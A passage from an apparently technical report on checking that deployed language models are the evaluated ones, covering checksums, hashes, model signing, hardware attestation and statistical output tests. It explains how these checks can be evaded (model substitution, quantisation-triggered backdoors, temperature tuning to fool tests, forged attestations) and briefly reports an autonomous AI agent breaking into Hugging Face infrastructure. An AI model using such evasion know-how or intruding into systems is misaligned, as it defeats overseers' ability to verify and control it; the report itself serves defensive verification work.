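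The lighter check did much worse on the router of a mixture-of-experts model, where it found only 55% as many faults as checksums did. A small error can change which expert the router chooses without making any number unusually large. Because the router does only a small part of the model's arithmetic, an operator could run full checksums there without adding much computation and use the lighter check elsewhere.

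Models quantised to integers are easier to check because adding integers involves no rounding, so any mismatch is an error. *Syndrome Decoding for Silent Data Corruption in Quantized Integer GPU Arithmetic* describes an existing scheme that compares only the remainders of the sums after division by 239. Flipping one bit changes an integer by a power of two, which is never a multiple of 239, so a single flip always changes the remainder. The paper also describes codes that can correct errors as well as detect them, but they require storing more sums.

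An exact check can still raise more alarms than an operator wants, because many errors don't affect the answer. Khosla describes a 2025 method by Tong Xie and colleagues that triggers a repair only when errors are large or frequent enough to matter. They set the thresholds to let accuracy fall by up to 0.5%. That loss may be acceptable for average quality, but average accuracy doesn't measure whether the model still refuses dangerous requests.

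Checking only a few layers could be enough to reveal a bad chip because, as Altenbernd and colleagues note, a hardware fault may persist through many calculations. The operator could then withdraw the replica, though users might already have received some wrong answers.

### What a passed check proves

A passed checksum shows that one operation gave the right result, within rounding error, for the inputs it received, but those inputs may already have been wrong. In serving, an undetected error can enter the KV cache, and later calculations that use the bad value correctly still pass their checks. When Altenbernd and colleagues switched the cache off, so that the model recomputed earlier keys and values for every new token, fewer faults changed the answer without being detected. Serving a model this way would take too much computation for most operators.

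The weights are inputs too, so the check can miss errors in them. Suppose a memory error changes the 6 in B to 7 before the multiplication starts. The product now has the rows (19, 23) and (43, 53), which add up to 42 and 96. The rows of the damaged B add up to 12 and 15, and multiplying A by these sums also gives 42 and 96. The check passes because the chip correctly multiplied A by the damaged B.

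An operator can catch this error by calculating the row sums of the weights once, when the server loads the model, and storing them. The stored sums for B are 11 and 15, which give 41 and 93 and reveal the change. This method detects only changes that happen after loading and are large enough to distinguish from rounding. If the server loaded a damaged file, the stored sums would match the damaged weights.

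These checks also fail to detect model substitution. If an operator replaced the evaluated model with a smaller one, the smaller model's arithmetic would still be correct, so the operator could run every check and truthfully report that none raised an alarm.

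## Can hashes and signatures show that the weights are intact?

A cryptographic hash can show that a weight file is identical to the one the evaluators tested, and a digital signature can show who released it. Neither proves that a server is using that file or that the weights in its accelerators' memory are still correct.

Operators need such methods because arithmetic checks can pass when a server has loaded a damaged file.

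### Hashes and hash trees

A hash function turns a file of any size into a short number. SHA-256, a common hash function, always produces 256 bits. Everyone who hashes the same file with it gets the same result, and changing even one bit of the file produces a completely different result. Unlike an arithmetic checksum in bfloat16, a hash needs no allowance for rounding, so it detects a change in the lowest fraction bit of a single weight.

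*Sentry* (Gan and Ghodsi, 2025) lists two properties that make hashes useful against attackers. It is very hard to find two inputs with the same hash, or to find an input that produces a given hash. An attacker therefore can't practically construct altered weights with the same hash as the originals. An accidental change would go undetected about once in 2<sup>256</sup> cases.

Hashing a large model takes time because the processor has to read every byte. At 2 gigabytes a second, one terabyte of weights takes about 500 seconds. Adding processors doesn't help with an ordinary hash, which combines each block of the file with the result from the blocks before it. A hash tree (or Merkle tree) avoids this by dividing the weights into shards and hashing each one separately. With 100 shards on 100 processors, hashing takes about five seconds, if the storage can supply data that fast.

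The software then combines the shard hashes in pairs until only one, the root, remains. With H for the hash function and h<sub>1</sub> to h<sub>4</sub> for the hashes of four shards:

1. h<sub>12</sub> = H(h<sub>1</sub>, h<sub>2</sub>) and h<sub>34</sub> = H(h<sub>3</sub>, h<sub>4</sub>)
2. root = H(h<sub>12</sub>, h<sub>34</sub>)

If shard 3 changes, h<sub>3</sub>, h<sub>34</sub> and the root change but the other shard hashes don't, so an engineer can see which shard to download again. Somebody who has only shard 3 can check that it belongs to the model by hashing it, combining the result with h<sub>4</sub> and h<sub>12</sub>, and comparing the answer with the root. For a model with 1,024 shards, this check takes ten extra hashes.

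### Signatures and public logs

A hash is only useful to someone who has the correct value to compare it with. An attacker who replaces a file on a website can also replace the hash posted beside it. Publishers can address this problem by computing a digital signature from the hash with a private key, which they keep secret. Anyone with the matching public key can check the signature, but nobody can make a new valid one without the private key.

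Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) reports that an autonomous AI agent system broke into part of the model-sharing platform's infrastructure in July 2026. The company found no evidence of tampering with public models, but anyone who had downloaded an unsigned model had to rely on that assessment. A signature from the model's publisher would have let them check for themselves.

A transparency log is a public list of signatures that nobody can quietly edit, because the software only allows additions. Sigstore's *Taming the Wild West of ML* describes how an open-source signing project uses one. The developer's training system proves its identity and receives a certificate that lasts just long enough to sign one model. The signature and the certificate then go into the log. If a rogue insider signs a model in the company's name, the false signature is visible in the log, but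 someone at the company still has to check the log to notice it. Sigstore's claim that this process prevents such releases is therefore a little too strong.

A valid signature also doesn't prove that a model is the one the evaluators tested. Kliukovkin (2026), in *Cold-Start Model Delivery in Kubernetes Inference Serving*, points out that an attacker who controls the storage could substitute an older signed version, or a different model signed by the same company. Either would pass a signature check. A user who cares about a particular evaluation therefore needs to check that the model's hash matches the hash of the evaluated model.

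### Who signs models

The main standard for signing models comes from the Open Source Security Foundation (OpenSSF), an industry group. Under this standard, the developer lists every file in a release with its hash and puts one signature on the whole list (Maruseac, Wickens and colleagues, 2025, *An Introduction to the OpenSSF Model Signing (OMS) Specification*). The list can include the weights, configuration files and tokenizer, which converts text into tokens.

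Some publishers already use the standard. NVIDIA has signed all its own models in its NGC catalogue since March 2025, according to its *Bringing Verifiable Trust to AI Models*. IBM signs every checkpoint of its Granite 4.0 models on Hugging Face, although it calls model signing "an experimental feature" in its instructions. OpenSSF's *Case Study* (2025) describes a prototype at Google's model hub, Kaggle, that signs models automatically when people upload them.

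Adoption is much less consistent elsewhere. *Conjunctive Poisoning in AI Supply-Chain Applications* (2026) reports that publishers on open hubs rarely sign a complete release. If they sign only the weights, an attacker can alter the template that wraps a user's prompt without invalidating the signature. Servers also seldom check signatures automatically. Kliukovkin has proposed that KServe, a widely used program for serving models, refuse to start a server if the signature check fails, but the proposal was still under review in July 2026.

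All these examples involve models that people can download. When a company offers a model only through its own service, signatures can help its servers reject a wrong file, but users have no file to check.

### Checking a file when it arrives

INTELLECT-2, a language model with 32 billion weights, relied on hash checks during training. *INTELLECT-2* (Jaghouar, Mattern and colleagues, 2025) describes how the developers trained the model further on answers that contributors around the world generated on their own computers. The trainers regularly sent these workers a new checkpoint, divided into shards. Each worker put the shards together, computed a SHA-256 hash of the result and compared it with the trainers' value. If the two differed, the worker discarded the checkpoint and tried the next one, because a second download would probably have finished too late to be useful.

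The team chose not to check individual shards. Shard checks would have let workers pass shards safely to each other, but the workers would then have seen each other's network addresses, which could have exposed them to attacks.

The hash check protects an honest worker from a damaged download. A dishonest worker could compute the correct hash and then run a different model, so the team also checked the workers' outputs.

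Kliukovkin measured how much time such a check adds, using files the size of typical model weights.

| Method | 14 GB | 140 GB |
|---|---|---|
| Download without hashing | 190.3 seconds | 2,220.4 seconds |
| Hash during the download | 190.4 seconds | 2,219.8 seconds |
| Hash after the download | 203.6 seconds | 3,406.8 seconds |

Hashing during the download took almost no extra time because the data arrived slowly, at about 63 megabytes a second for the larger file. On a much faster connection, a single hash could become the bottleneck, and a hash tree would be more useful. Hashing the larger file after the download added 53% to the time because the machine had to read the whole file from disk again.

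But the faster method can miss silent corruption. It hashes the data as it arrives, not the copy that the machine writes to disk, so it can't detect an error made during the write. An operator could catch such an error by hashing the weights again as the server loads them.

### When a conversion changes the hash

Quantising a model changes its hash, and so does merging an adapter (a small set of extra weights from fine-tuning) into the main model. Resharding also changes the file hashes, although it only divides the same numbers among the files differently. Engineers can handle resharding by hashing each tensor instead of each file, as long as they don't split any tensors. Quantised or merged weights are harder to check because the numbers have changed.

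Whoever converts the model can sign the new file, but the signature only proves who made it. To show that the file came from the evaluated weights, someone else has to repeat the conversion and get the same result. *What You Sign Is Not What You Run* (Liu and Tsai, 2026) examined 198 of the most downloaded collections of quantised models on Hugging Face. The original weights and any calibration data were available for up to 148 of them. None recorded everything needed to reproduce the conversion reliably, and in particular none fully described the software and hardware set-up.

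Liu and Tsai then tried to reproduce eight files from four collections. They succeeded with one using only the publisher's descriptions. They succeeded with seven on one type of processor after adding two details missing from the descriptions: the precision chosen for each tensor and a compiler setting that controls rounding.

The compiler setting determines whether the processor rounds once or twice when it multiplies two numbers and adds a third. Suppose a computer keeps three significant digits and calculates 1.01 × 1.01 − 1.02. If it rounds the product, 1.0201, to 1.02 before subtracting, it gets 0. If it rounds only at the end, it gets 0.0001. During quantisation, a difference like this can change the scale shared by a block of weights, and therefore the numbers stored in the file. Fixing the setting had no measurable effect on the quality of the one model Liu and Tsai tested, but the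 fix was still not the default in September 2026.

Some conversions also use calibration data, which records how much each weight matters when the model processes sample text. Liu and Tsai recomputed this data for one model from the same text. None of the 186 entries matched the published ones exactly, and using the new data changed 141 of the 335 tensors in the quantised model. A publisher therefore needs to release the calibration data itself, along with its hash.

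Accepting small differences instead of an exact match would leave room for tampering. In a model with 1.5 billion weights, two untampered conversions differed in 0.22% of the quantised weights. Liu and Tsai estimate that an attacker could hide about two million small changes within the differences a checker would have to allow. In one test, they made the model complete "the opposite of hot is" with "hot", and none of their statistical checks caught the change.

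Repeating only part of the conversion is also a weak test. If 10 blocks in a million are wrong, a checker has to redo about 26% of the million, chosen at random, for a 95% chance of finding an error. If only one block is wrong, the checker has to redo 95% for the same chance.

To detect accidental faults, an operator can run the whole conversion on two machines of the same type with the same software and compare the hashes. Liu and Tsai ran 16 set-ups ten times each, and every run of a given set-up produced the same hash. A mismatch would therefore be a good reason to suspect a defective device.

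Reproducing a conversion shows that it was faithful, but not that the result is safe. Liu and Tsai cite attacks that prepare a model to misbehave only after quantisation. An honest conversion of such a model would reproduce the bad behaviour exactly. Evaluating the converted file is the better remedy because it tests the weights that users will get. This is practical for a company that serves one or two versions, but one publisher in the study offered 23 quantised versions of the same small model.

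### Damaged weights and defective processors

A hash describes the bits a file contains when the hash is computed. If a machine damages the weights and then hashes them, every copy of the damaged file will pass later checks. A developer who waits until after the evaluation to hash the file could therefore certify weights that nobody tested. It is safer to hash the file before the evaluation and have the evaluators confirm the hash when they load the file.

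The processor that computes the hash may be defective. This usually causes a false alarm, since a wrong hash is extremely unlikely to match the expected value. A damaged file could still pass if the fault affected the comparison, or if the machine hashed a correct copy in memory while the copy on disk was damaged.

Hashing the stored file on a second machine guards against both errors. It also catches a processor that makes the same mistake every time and so produces the same wrong hash on every check. For a terabyte of weights, the second hash takes another 500 seconds in one stream, or five seconds across 100 processors.

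### Rechecking the weights in memory

Servers that check a model's hash typically do so once, when they start. Kliukovkin notes that in KServe, the serving program can restart and reread the stored files without a new check. The copy in accelerator memory can also change after loading, as in the ByteDance case where error-correcting code missed a changed bit.

Gan and Ghodsi's system, Sentry, hashes weights directly in GPU memory. The largest model they tested had 1.6 billion weights and took up to 26 seconds to hash on a CPU, depending on the hash function. The GPU was up to 269 times faster, which suggests that it could hash the model in about a tenth of a second. The versions that used the least memory needed an extra 54 megabytes for this model. Four types of GPU produced identical hashes because hashing uses only whole-number operations.

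At that speed, an accelerator holding 80 gigabytes of weights would need about one second per check, so hourly checks would take less than 0.03% of its time. This is an extrapolation, because Gan and Ghodsi hashed models as they loaded. On a busy server, the check and users' requests would compete for access to memory.

With hourly checks, a replica can also keep using a changed weight until the next one. If the weight changes at a random moment, the delay averages half an hour, so a replica writing 1,000 answers an hour would produce about 500 with the wrong weight.

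The hash of the weights in memory may not match the file's hash, because serving software often rearranges or quantises weights as it loads them. The operator can instead load the model on two healthy machines, confirm that their in-memory hashes match and save that hash as the reference. Sentry can also hash each layer separately, so the operator could see which layer had changed.

### Putting the hash in the evaluation report

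An evaluation report could identify the tested model exactly by giving the hash of the file that the evaluators loaded. A company can publish this hash without revealing the weights, although anyone with a stolen copy could use it to confirm that the copy was genuine. An auditor who later had access to the company's servers could hash the weights there and compare the two hashes.

Publishing such a hash is not standard practice. Developers' system cards, which report pre-release test results, generally identify a model by name and version. The OpenSSF standard allows extra information, and Maruseac and colleagues say the group is working with the Coalition for Secure AI (CoSAI), another industry body, to add details such as the training data and hardware. CoSAI's *Signing ML Artifacts* (2025) sets out the broader aim of tamper-proof records about models. Evaluation results linked to a weight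 hash would fit well in such a record.

Outside evaluators who test a model only through the company's service can't compute the hash, so they have to accept the company's value. A dishonest operator can also copy the published hash into a report while serving another model. To connect the hash to a running machine, an outsider needs evidence that the operator can't simply copy or make up, such as a measurement signed by the hardware.

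## Can hardware attestation show which model a machine has loaded?

Hardware attestation can show that a machine loaded weights with a particular hash, as long as the chip is secure and the code that computed the hash is sound. It doesn't show that the machine calculates correctly with those weights.

Attestation relies on a trusted execution environment (TEE), a protected area of a computer whose contents the machine's operator is not meant to read or alter. Older TEEs hold a single program, while newer ones, such as Intel's TDX, hold a whole virtual machine, a software-defined computer with its own operating system. The processor encrypts the virtual machine's memory and blocks the operator's other software from accessing it.

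### From the chip's key to the weight hash

Suppose an auditor wants to know which weights a company's server has loaded. In slightly simplified form, attestation takes these steps:

1. When the virtual machine starts, the hardware hashes its starting code. This hash is called a measurement.
2. The measured code loads the weights and hashes them.
3. The auditor sends a challenge, a random number that nobody has used before.
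4. The code passes the weight hash and the challenge to the hardware. The hardware adds the measurement and signs everything with a key that the operator can't read.
5. The auditor checks the signature against the chip maker's certificates and confirms that the challenge is the right one. The auditor then compares the measurement with a reference value, which is the measurement of the approved code, and the weight hash with the one in the evaluation report.

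Duddu and He (2026), in *Trusted Model Environment for Private Semantic Computations*, give a formula for the basic signed statement, which covers only the code and the challenge. Adding the weights gives

signature = Sign<sub>chip key</sub>(H(code), H(weights), challenge).

The challenge stops the operator from reusing an old statement. If the operator wrote new code that always reported the evaluated model's hash, that code would have a different measurement, and the auditor would reject it.

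A virtual machine loads a lot of software after its starting code, and the hardware has to account for that too. According to Google Cloud's *Confidential VM attestation*, TDX measures the firmware into one register and the rest of the start-up software into others. One of these registers also accepts measurements from the user's own programs, such as a weight hash. Software can add to such a register but can't overwrite it, because each addition sets

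new value = H(old value, new measurement).

A program that loads late therefore can't erase the record of what loaded before it.

The auditor also needs trustworthy reference values. If the server's code is secret, the auditor has to accept the developer's value and learns only that something with that measurement is running. *Attestable Audit* (Imamura, 2026) proposes keeping the weights secret but publishing the server's code. The auditor can then read the code, build it and compute the measurement independently. The auditor can also trust the server's reported weight hash, because the code shows how the server computes it.

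### Linking a test score to a running model

A weight hash identifies a model but gives no information about its behaviour. In *Attestable Audits*, Schnabl, Hugenroth and colleagues (2025) link the hash to test results by also running the evaluation inside a trusted execution environment (TEE). The developer and the auditor each encrypt their files so that only the TEE can open them. The TEE runs the test and signs a statement containing the score and the hashes of the weights, test code and test questions. The statement goes into a public log.

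When the developer later serves the model, another TEE fetches the statement and hashes the weights it receives. It runs the model only if this hash matches the one in the statement, and each answer then comes with a signed record linking it to the prompt, the model and the test score. The auditor never sees the weights, and the developer can't train the model on the test questions because they are kept hidden from it. The hash check also keeps an honest developer from accidentally deploying the wrong version or a damaged file.

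The same system can convert a model by having a TEE quantise the weights and sign a statement linking the hash of the original weights to the hash of the quantised ones, so nobody has to repeat the conversion to check it. Schnabl and colleagues suggest that a developer could also have the quantised version audited and then deploy the original. That audit is much weaker evidence about the deployed model, because the two versions can behave differently. In their tests, a 4-bit version of an eight-billion-weight Llama model answered 51.4% of general-knowledge questions correctly, compared with 58.9% for the 16-bit version, although the set-ups also differed in how much text the model could process at once.

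A signed score can also mislead because, as Imamura points out, a developer can run many audits and publish only the favourable results. Even repeating the same audit could produce a higher score. Schnabl and colleagues ran the 4-bit model on three set-ups and got scores between 48.6% and 52.6%, a spread they attribute to random sampling. Imamura proposes that whoever relies on the audit specify its settings in advance. They could also require the developer to log the start of every run, which would expose missing results.

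*Making AI-Assisted Grant Evaluation Auditable without Exposing the Model* (Bicakci, 2026) applies attestation to a public agency that uses a language model to help assess grant applications. The agency wants to keep its model and scoring rubric secret so that applicants can't tailor applications to them, but a rejected applicant may want proof that the agency used the approved ones. For each application, the TEE signs a bundle that covers the submitted file, the cleaned-up text given to the model, the model, the rubric, the prompt template and the output. The agency has to publish the approved hashes beforehand so that it can't change them after a complaint. Bicakci would prefer an independent body to keep the list of hashes, because an agency that keeps its own has a conflict of interest.

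*PAL\*M* (Chantasantitam, Caulfield and colleagues, 2026) extends signed records to training, fine-tuning, quantisation and conversations. An auditor can follow a model from one record to the next because the hash of the fine-tuned model should reappear in the evaluation and serving records.

Large datasets cause a problem here because they often stay on an ordinary disk, where the operator could change an item after the TEE has hashed it. PAL\*M therefore hashes each item as the TEE reads it. Training usually reads items in random order, and an ordinary hash of the whole sequence would change with the order. PAL\*M instead multiplies the hashes of the individual items together, keeping only the remainder after division by a large prime number q:

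dataset hash = h(item 1, 1) × h(item 2, 2) × … × h(item n, n) mod q.

The hashes can be multiplied in any order without changing the product. But each hash includes the item's position in the dataset, so the product changes if the operator swaps two items on the disk.

| Design | What the signed record links | What stays secret | Reported overhead |
|---|---|---|---|
| Schnabl and colleagues | Weights, test code, questions and score, then each prompt and answer | Weights, test code and questions | About 48 times the price of an ordinary GPU, on CPUs |
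| Chantasantitam and colleagues | Inputs and outputs of training, evaluation or serving, with the GPU's own report | Weights and datasets | Up to about 13% for common model tasks, on top of confidential mode |
| Imamura | Code or weights, audit settings and verdict | Code or weights | No timings given |
| Bicakci | Application, model, rubric, prompt template and output | Model and rubric | Not measured |

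Imamura's prototype checks short programs for security flaws rather than testing a language model, and Bicakci's system is only a design. The evidence on running attested evaluations therefore comes from the other two projects.

### Confidential GPUs and the slowdown

Schnabl and colleagues ran their model on CPUs because the Amazon TEE they used didn't support GPUs. It produced 1.84 tokens a second, compared with 202 on an ordinary GPU. They put the cost at 21.7 times that of the GPU, but this ratio matches their price for the same number of CPU cores without a TEE, which was $2.61 per 100,000 tokens, compared with $0.12 for the GPU. Their price with the TEE was $5.80, or about 48 times the GPU price. Using CPUs therefore raised the price about 22 times, and adding the TEE raised it a further 2.2 times.

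When a GPU does the calculations, it needs protection too, because the weights and the user's text pass through its memory. Some newer GPUs, including Nvidia's H100, therefore have a confidential mode, in which the GPU measures its firmware and settings and produces a signed report. It also sets up an encrypted connection with the virtual machine on the CPU, so the operator can't read or alter the data travelling between them. PAL\*M includes the GPU's report in its evidence, so an auditor would notice that the report was missing if the operator had used an ordinary GPU.

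Chantasantitam and colleagues measured how much time their records added on an H100. The results for an eight-billion-weight Llama model were:

| Task | Without records | With records | Increase |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning, data on disk | 258.1 minutes | 261.7 minutes | 1.4% |
| General-knowledge test, data in memory | 7.73 minutes | 7.93 minutes | 2.6% |
| General-knowledge test, data on disk | 7.80 minutes | 8.78 minutes | 13% |
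| One question | 14.5 seconds | 43.3 seconds | 198% |
| Conversation of 50 questions | 227.0 seconds | 256.2 seconds | 13% |

Most of the extra time for a single question was spent hashing the model's 15 gigabytes of weights, which took roughly 27 seconds. Producing the signed reports took about one second. If a server hashed the weights once and then answered thousands of questions, the delay per question would be negligible. Hashing on the GPU, as Gan and Ghodsi's system does, should be much faster.

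Both time columns come from machines already in confidential mode, so the table leaves out any slowdown from the mode itself. Chantasantitam and colleagues leave that measurement to earlier work. Schnabl and colleagues expect a version of their system on confidential GPUs to have an overhead "as small as 5×", but they didn't build one. That estimate isn't enough to predict the overhead for a particular service, which an operator would have to measure with the service's own model and text lengths.

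Model size is another obstacle. Schnabl and colleagues noted in 2025 that the H100's confidential mode didn't support using several GPUs together. PAL\*M assumes that the weights fit on one GPU, which had 94 gigabytes of memory in the prototype, and leaves distributed training to future work. A model spread across many GPUs would need a report from each GPU and protected connections between them.

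### Checking a model on a phone

Phone TEEs typically have only 10 to 32 megabytes of protected memory, far too little for a language model. *AttestLLM* (Zhang, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) aims to help a phone maker detect when somebody, such as a reseller, has replaced the model the maker installed. It runs the model in ordinary memory and checks parts of it from a TEE whose memory has been enlarged to 512 megabytes.

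Before release, the phone maker slightly adjusts each layer so that its response to secret test inputs contains a hidden signature, or watermark. While the model is running, the TEE picks a few layers at random after every 100 tokens and checks their signatures. Suppose the model has L layers, somebody has altered t of them, and the TEE checks k each time. If every altered layer fails when checked, the chance that r rounds of checks all miss the change is

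(C(L − t, k) / C(L, k))<sup>r</sup>,

where C(a, b) is the number of ways to choose b layers from a. For a model with 36 layers, four of them altered, and four checked in each round, the chance is about 0.7% after ten rounds, or 1,000 tokens. If only one layer has changed, it rises to about 31%.

The checks made the model 8–9% slower on average, whereas running the whole model inside the TEE added more than 470%. But the method relies on the phone's operating system being secure, so it wouldn't stop somebody who controlled it. It also checks for a signature instead of comparing every bit, so it could miss a small change to the weights that leaves the signature intact.

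### What companies have deployed

Apple launched Private Cloud Compute in 2024 to run AI tasks too demanding for its phones and computers. Before sending a request, the user's device checks that the server's attested software matches a public log, as Apple's *Private Cloud Compute* requires. Apple has since extended the service to Google's data centres, using Nvidia GPUs and Intel processors with TDX. In *Expanding Private Cloud Compute*, Apple promises that researchers will be able to inspect all the software in its compiled form, but doesn't mention a hash of the weights.

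Outside researchers still had to judge from the answers whether Apple's model had changed. Dittmar, Stephan and colleagues (2026), in *Unlocking Apple's Private Cloud Compute*, tested the service from December 2025 to early March 2026. They repeated some of their earlier prompts, got the same results and concluded that the model had not changed, even though a new one had been announced in January. This is reasonable evidence against a large change, but a few repeated prompts could easily miss a small one.

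Dittmar and colleagues also found that the live service didn't always behave as its published source code suggested. The code checks the signature on the token that gives a device access, but the servers accepted tokens whose signatures the researchers had overwritten with zeros. The check seems to have been switched off. An auditor therefore needs to know the server's settings as well as its code. Apple doesn't make its builds reproducible, so researchers can't compile the source to confirm that it matches the software on the servers.

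Google's Private AI Compute runs Gemini models on TPUs. At launch, Google relied on an outside auditor to validate the design and said it planned to add more ways for outsiders to verify the system. NCC Group (2025) spent at least 85 person-days reviewing it, including the attestation between some of its internal parts. An expert review can find design errors that attestation would miss, but users can't rely on it to check which model is answering months later.

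Companies also sell confidential inference to businesses. Cohere's *Confidential Computing Primer* describes a service that runs models in confidential virtual machines and checks them with Intel's attestation service. Cohere's *Security Model* lists Cohere among the parties that customers don't have to trust, and says customers can check its open, reproducibly built code. Some firmware from the hardware and cloud companies remains closed. Bicakci describes a Microsoft service whose public policy specifies the approved versions of the model, the serving software and the system prompt. Anthropic's *Confidential Inference Paper* sets out the interests of the model's owner, the user and the company that provides the computers.

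Companies have built these services mainly to keep users' data and model weights away from cloud operators, not to prove which model is running. NVIDIA's *Trust & Threat Model* says that confidential deployment doesn't protect against a malicious virtual machine supplied by the model provider. In model substitution, the user's concern is that the provider itself will swap the model.

To check that a server is running the frontier model that was evaluated, an outsider would need the hash of the model's weights in the evaluation report and the same hash in the server's attestation. Apple's published software and Google's outside audit are useful, but neither provides these matching hashes.

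### Who has to be trustworthy

Anyone who relies on attestation has to trust the company whose key signs the statements. Amazon both signs the statements for its TEE and runs the data centre. Schnabl and colleagues suggest repeating an audit on hardware from several makers, so that users can choose which maker to trust. This makes a false result harder to present as genuine but increases the risk to secrecy, because every TEE receives the weights and a single insecure one could leak them. For some components on Google Cloud, Apple requires attestation from at least two independent vendors.

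Researchers have shown that people with physical access to a machine can extract signing keys from current TEEs and forge attestations, so Imamura recommends that a neutral party host the machines that run audits. This recommendation is hard to follow when a developer serves its model from its own data centre.

Attestation also fails to show which model is running if the measured code hashes one file and then runs another, because the signature would still be valid. Publishing the code lets experts look for such tricks, but they could miss one, especially in a large program. If somebody finds a security flaw in the TEE's firmware, the chip maker can revoke its approval of that version. Imamura notes that audit statements signed under the old version then fail verification, and the developer has to run the audits again.

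### What else the attestation has to cover

An attestation covers one machine, while a popular model may run on thousands. A dishonest operator could show an auditor a server running the evaluated model and send ordinary users to a different server. Encryption can prevent this if the user's device checks the attestation before encrypting the request so that only the attested TEE can decrypt it. But the device has to perform the check properly, and the operator often supplies the app that does so.

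The app may also choose between models. Dittmar and colleagues found that Apple's software sends each request to either the small model on the device or the larger one in the cloud, without telling the user. Attesting the cloud server gives no information about answers that came from the device.

Even with the right weights on the right server, other software can change the model's behaviour. The three changes that made Claude Code worse in 2026 were all outside the weights, so an attestation that covered only the weight hash would not have changed. An attestation also needs to cover the system prompt, the sampling settings and any filters on the answers. It needs to cover the compiler too, since a compiler fault contributed to one of Anthropic's bugs in 2025.

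PAL\*M's record of a conversation covers the weights, the tokenizer, the questions and the answers. It has no separate entry for sampling settings, so these would have to be part of the measured virtual machine. Measuring everything also means that if an operator updates the serving software every week, the measurement changes every week and somebody has to approve a new reference value.

A TEE is meant to stop the operator from altering the weights, but it doesn't stop the memory from failing. A server that hashes its weights only at start-up would keep attesting the original hash even after a memory fault corrupted them. Hashing the weights again after each challenge would show whether they were intact at that moment.

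### Correct weights, wrong arithmetic

A defective GPU can still produce a valid attestation, because the signed statement doesn't depend on whether the GPU's arithmetic is right. If the GPU miscalculated during an evaluation, the TEE would sign a wrong score, and the signature would make that score look more reliable than it was.

An operator could reduce this risk by including arithmetic checks in the measured code. Outsiders would then know that the checks had run, without trusting the operator's word. The checks would still miss some errors.

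## Can a model's outputs show which model produced them?

Anyone who collects enough of a service's answers can usually detect a swapped model, and sometimes a heavily quantised one. Someone who also has the weights can rerun the computation and catch smaller changes. When the weights are secret, a cryptographic proof can replace the rerun, but the leading systems as of November 2026 need roughly 40 to 95 times as much computation to produce the proof as to produce the answer.

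Unlike attestation, these methods don't require trust in the serving machine, but they have to distinguish output differences caused by a changed model from those that normally occur between healthy servers.

### Why healthy servers disagree

Thinking Machines traced most of this disagreement to batch size, the number of requests a server processes together. A GPU that repeats one matrix multiplication on the same data normally returns the same bits every time. But the fastest way to divide the work among the GPU's cores depends on the batch size, and a different division changes the order of the additions. Users can't control the batch size, because it depends on how many other people are using the service.

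In the test mentioned earlier, Thinking Machines gave a Qwen model with 235 billion weights the same prompt about Richard Feynman 1,000 times and got 80 different answers. The answers were identical for the first 102 tokens. At the 103rd, 992 answers began to give Feynman's birthplace as "Queens, New York" and eight as "New York City".

Batch-invariant kernels solve this problem by adding numbers in the same order whatever the batch size. When computing attention, a server normally divides a long text into however many parts will keep the GPU busy. A batch-invariant kernel instead uses parts of a fixed size. If that size is 256 tokens, it always divides 1,000 tokens into three parts of 256 and one of 232. When all the kernels were batch-invariant, all 1,000 answers were identical.

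The batch-invariant kernels made the server slower. A model with eight billion weights took 26 seconds to write 1,000 short answers on one GPU with the usual kernels. It took 55 seconds with the first batch-invariant version and 42 seconds, about 60% longer than normal, after an improvement to attention. Thinking Machines also reports a loss of about 20% for matrix multiplication alone.

Other developers have since taken up the idea. LMSYS's *Towards Deterministic Inference in SGLang and Reproducible RL Training* (2025) describes how SGLang, an open-source serving program, builds on these kernels to make inference deterministic. DeepSeek's technical report on its V4 model also covers batch-invariant kernels.

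If a service used them, a verifier with the same weights, software and type of GPU could rerun an answer and require an exact match. A different GPU or software version could still round differently. Verifiers of ordinary services therefore have to allow for some disagreement.

### Comparing samples of text

Gao, Liang and Guestrin (2024), in *Model Equality Testing*, treated the identification of a model as a standard statistical problem. A tester sends the same prompts to the service and to a trusted copy of the model, then asks whether both sets of answers could have come from the same distribution. One way to measure the similarity of two answers is to count the positions at which their characters agree. The distance between the two sets is then

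average similarity within the service's answers + average similarity within the trusted copy's answers − 2 × average similarity between the two sets.

If both sets come from the same model, the distance should be close to zero. The tester flags the service if the distance is above a threshold that only, say, 5% of same-model comparisons would exceed by chance.

This test needs only text, so the trusted copy can be a closed service. *Real Money, Fake Models* (2026) compared three "shadow APIs", unofficial services that claim to offer well-known models, with the official versions. The test flagged one service's GPT-5 and GPT-4o-mini on both mathematics and science questions. According to the paper, passing doesn't certify a service, because the result applies only to the prompts tested.

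Quantisation is harder to detect. *Auditing Black-Box LLM APIs with a Rank-Based Uniformity Test* (Zhu, Ye and colleagues, 2025) describes a test that uses a local model's probabilities to rank one answer from the service among typically 100 from the local model. If the models are the same, every rank should be equally likely. Neither this test nor two alternatives reliably detected 8-bit versions of a Gemma model and a Mistral model. The rank test did better than the alternatives at detecting a hidden system prompt designed to defeat the model's safety training, a change that a hash of the weights would miss.

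An operator can also make substitution harder to detect by swapping the model for only some requests. *Which Model Is Actually Serving You?* (2026) estimates the number of queries a tester needs as

m = ln(1/δ) / (ε × q),

where ε is the share of requests that go to the substitute, q is the chance that one substituted answer looks suspicious, and δ is the acceptable chance of missing the substitution. For a 4-bit version of a small Qwen model, q was 0.42 with a prompt that allowed varied answers. If the substitute handled 10% of requests, the tester would need about 72 queries for a 95% chance of seeing a suspicious substituted answer. With a prompt that had more predictable answers, q was only 0.06.

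The estimate of 72 queries looks too low for a practical audit. The paper reports a false-positive rate of about 5%. If that applies to each query, 72 answers from an honest service would include about four suspicious ones, compared with about six from the mixed service. Telling the two services apart reliably would take several hundred queries.

Moonshot AI, which develops the openly published Kimi models, checks other companies that serve them by comparing simple statistics about how the served model calls external tools with those from a reference version. *DiFR* (Karvonen, Reuter and colleagues, 2025) reports that some vendors of Kimi K2 reached only 61–72% similarity. Such a low score shows that a vendor's deployment differs from the reference in some way, but it doesn't show how.

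A dishonest operator can also adjust a model to pass a statistical test. Karvonen and colleagues considered a test that measures how improbable the service's text is, on average, under the reference model. They quantised a Llama model to four bits, then adjusted its temperature (the setting that controls how random its output is) until this average matched the original model's. The test then distinguished the two models little better than chance.

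Statistical comparison is useful for detecting a crude model swap and often for detecting 4-bit quantisation. It would probably miss a few changed weights unless they affected many answers. It is almost useless for detecting a chip that rarely fails, because very few of the sampled answers would contain an error.

### Rerunning the computation

A verifier who holds the weights can examine each answer much more closely. The verifier runs the model once on the prompt and finished answer together to get its probabilities at every position. Karvonen and colleagues say this often processes three to five times as many tokens per second as generating the answer did, because the GPU can handle all the tokens in parallel.

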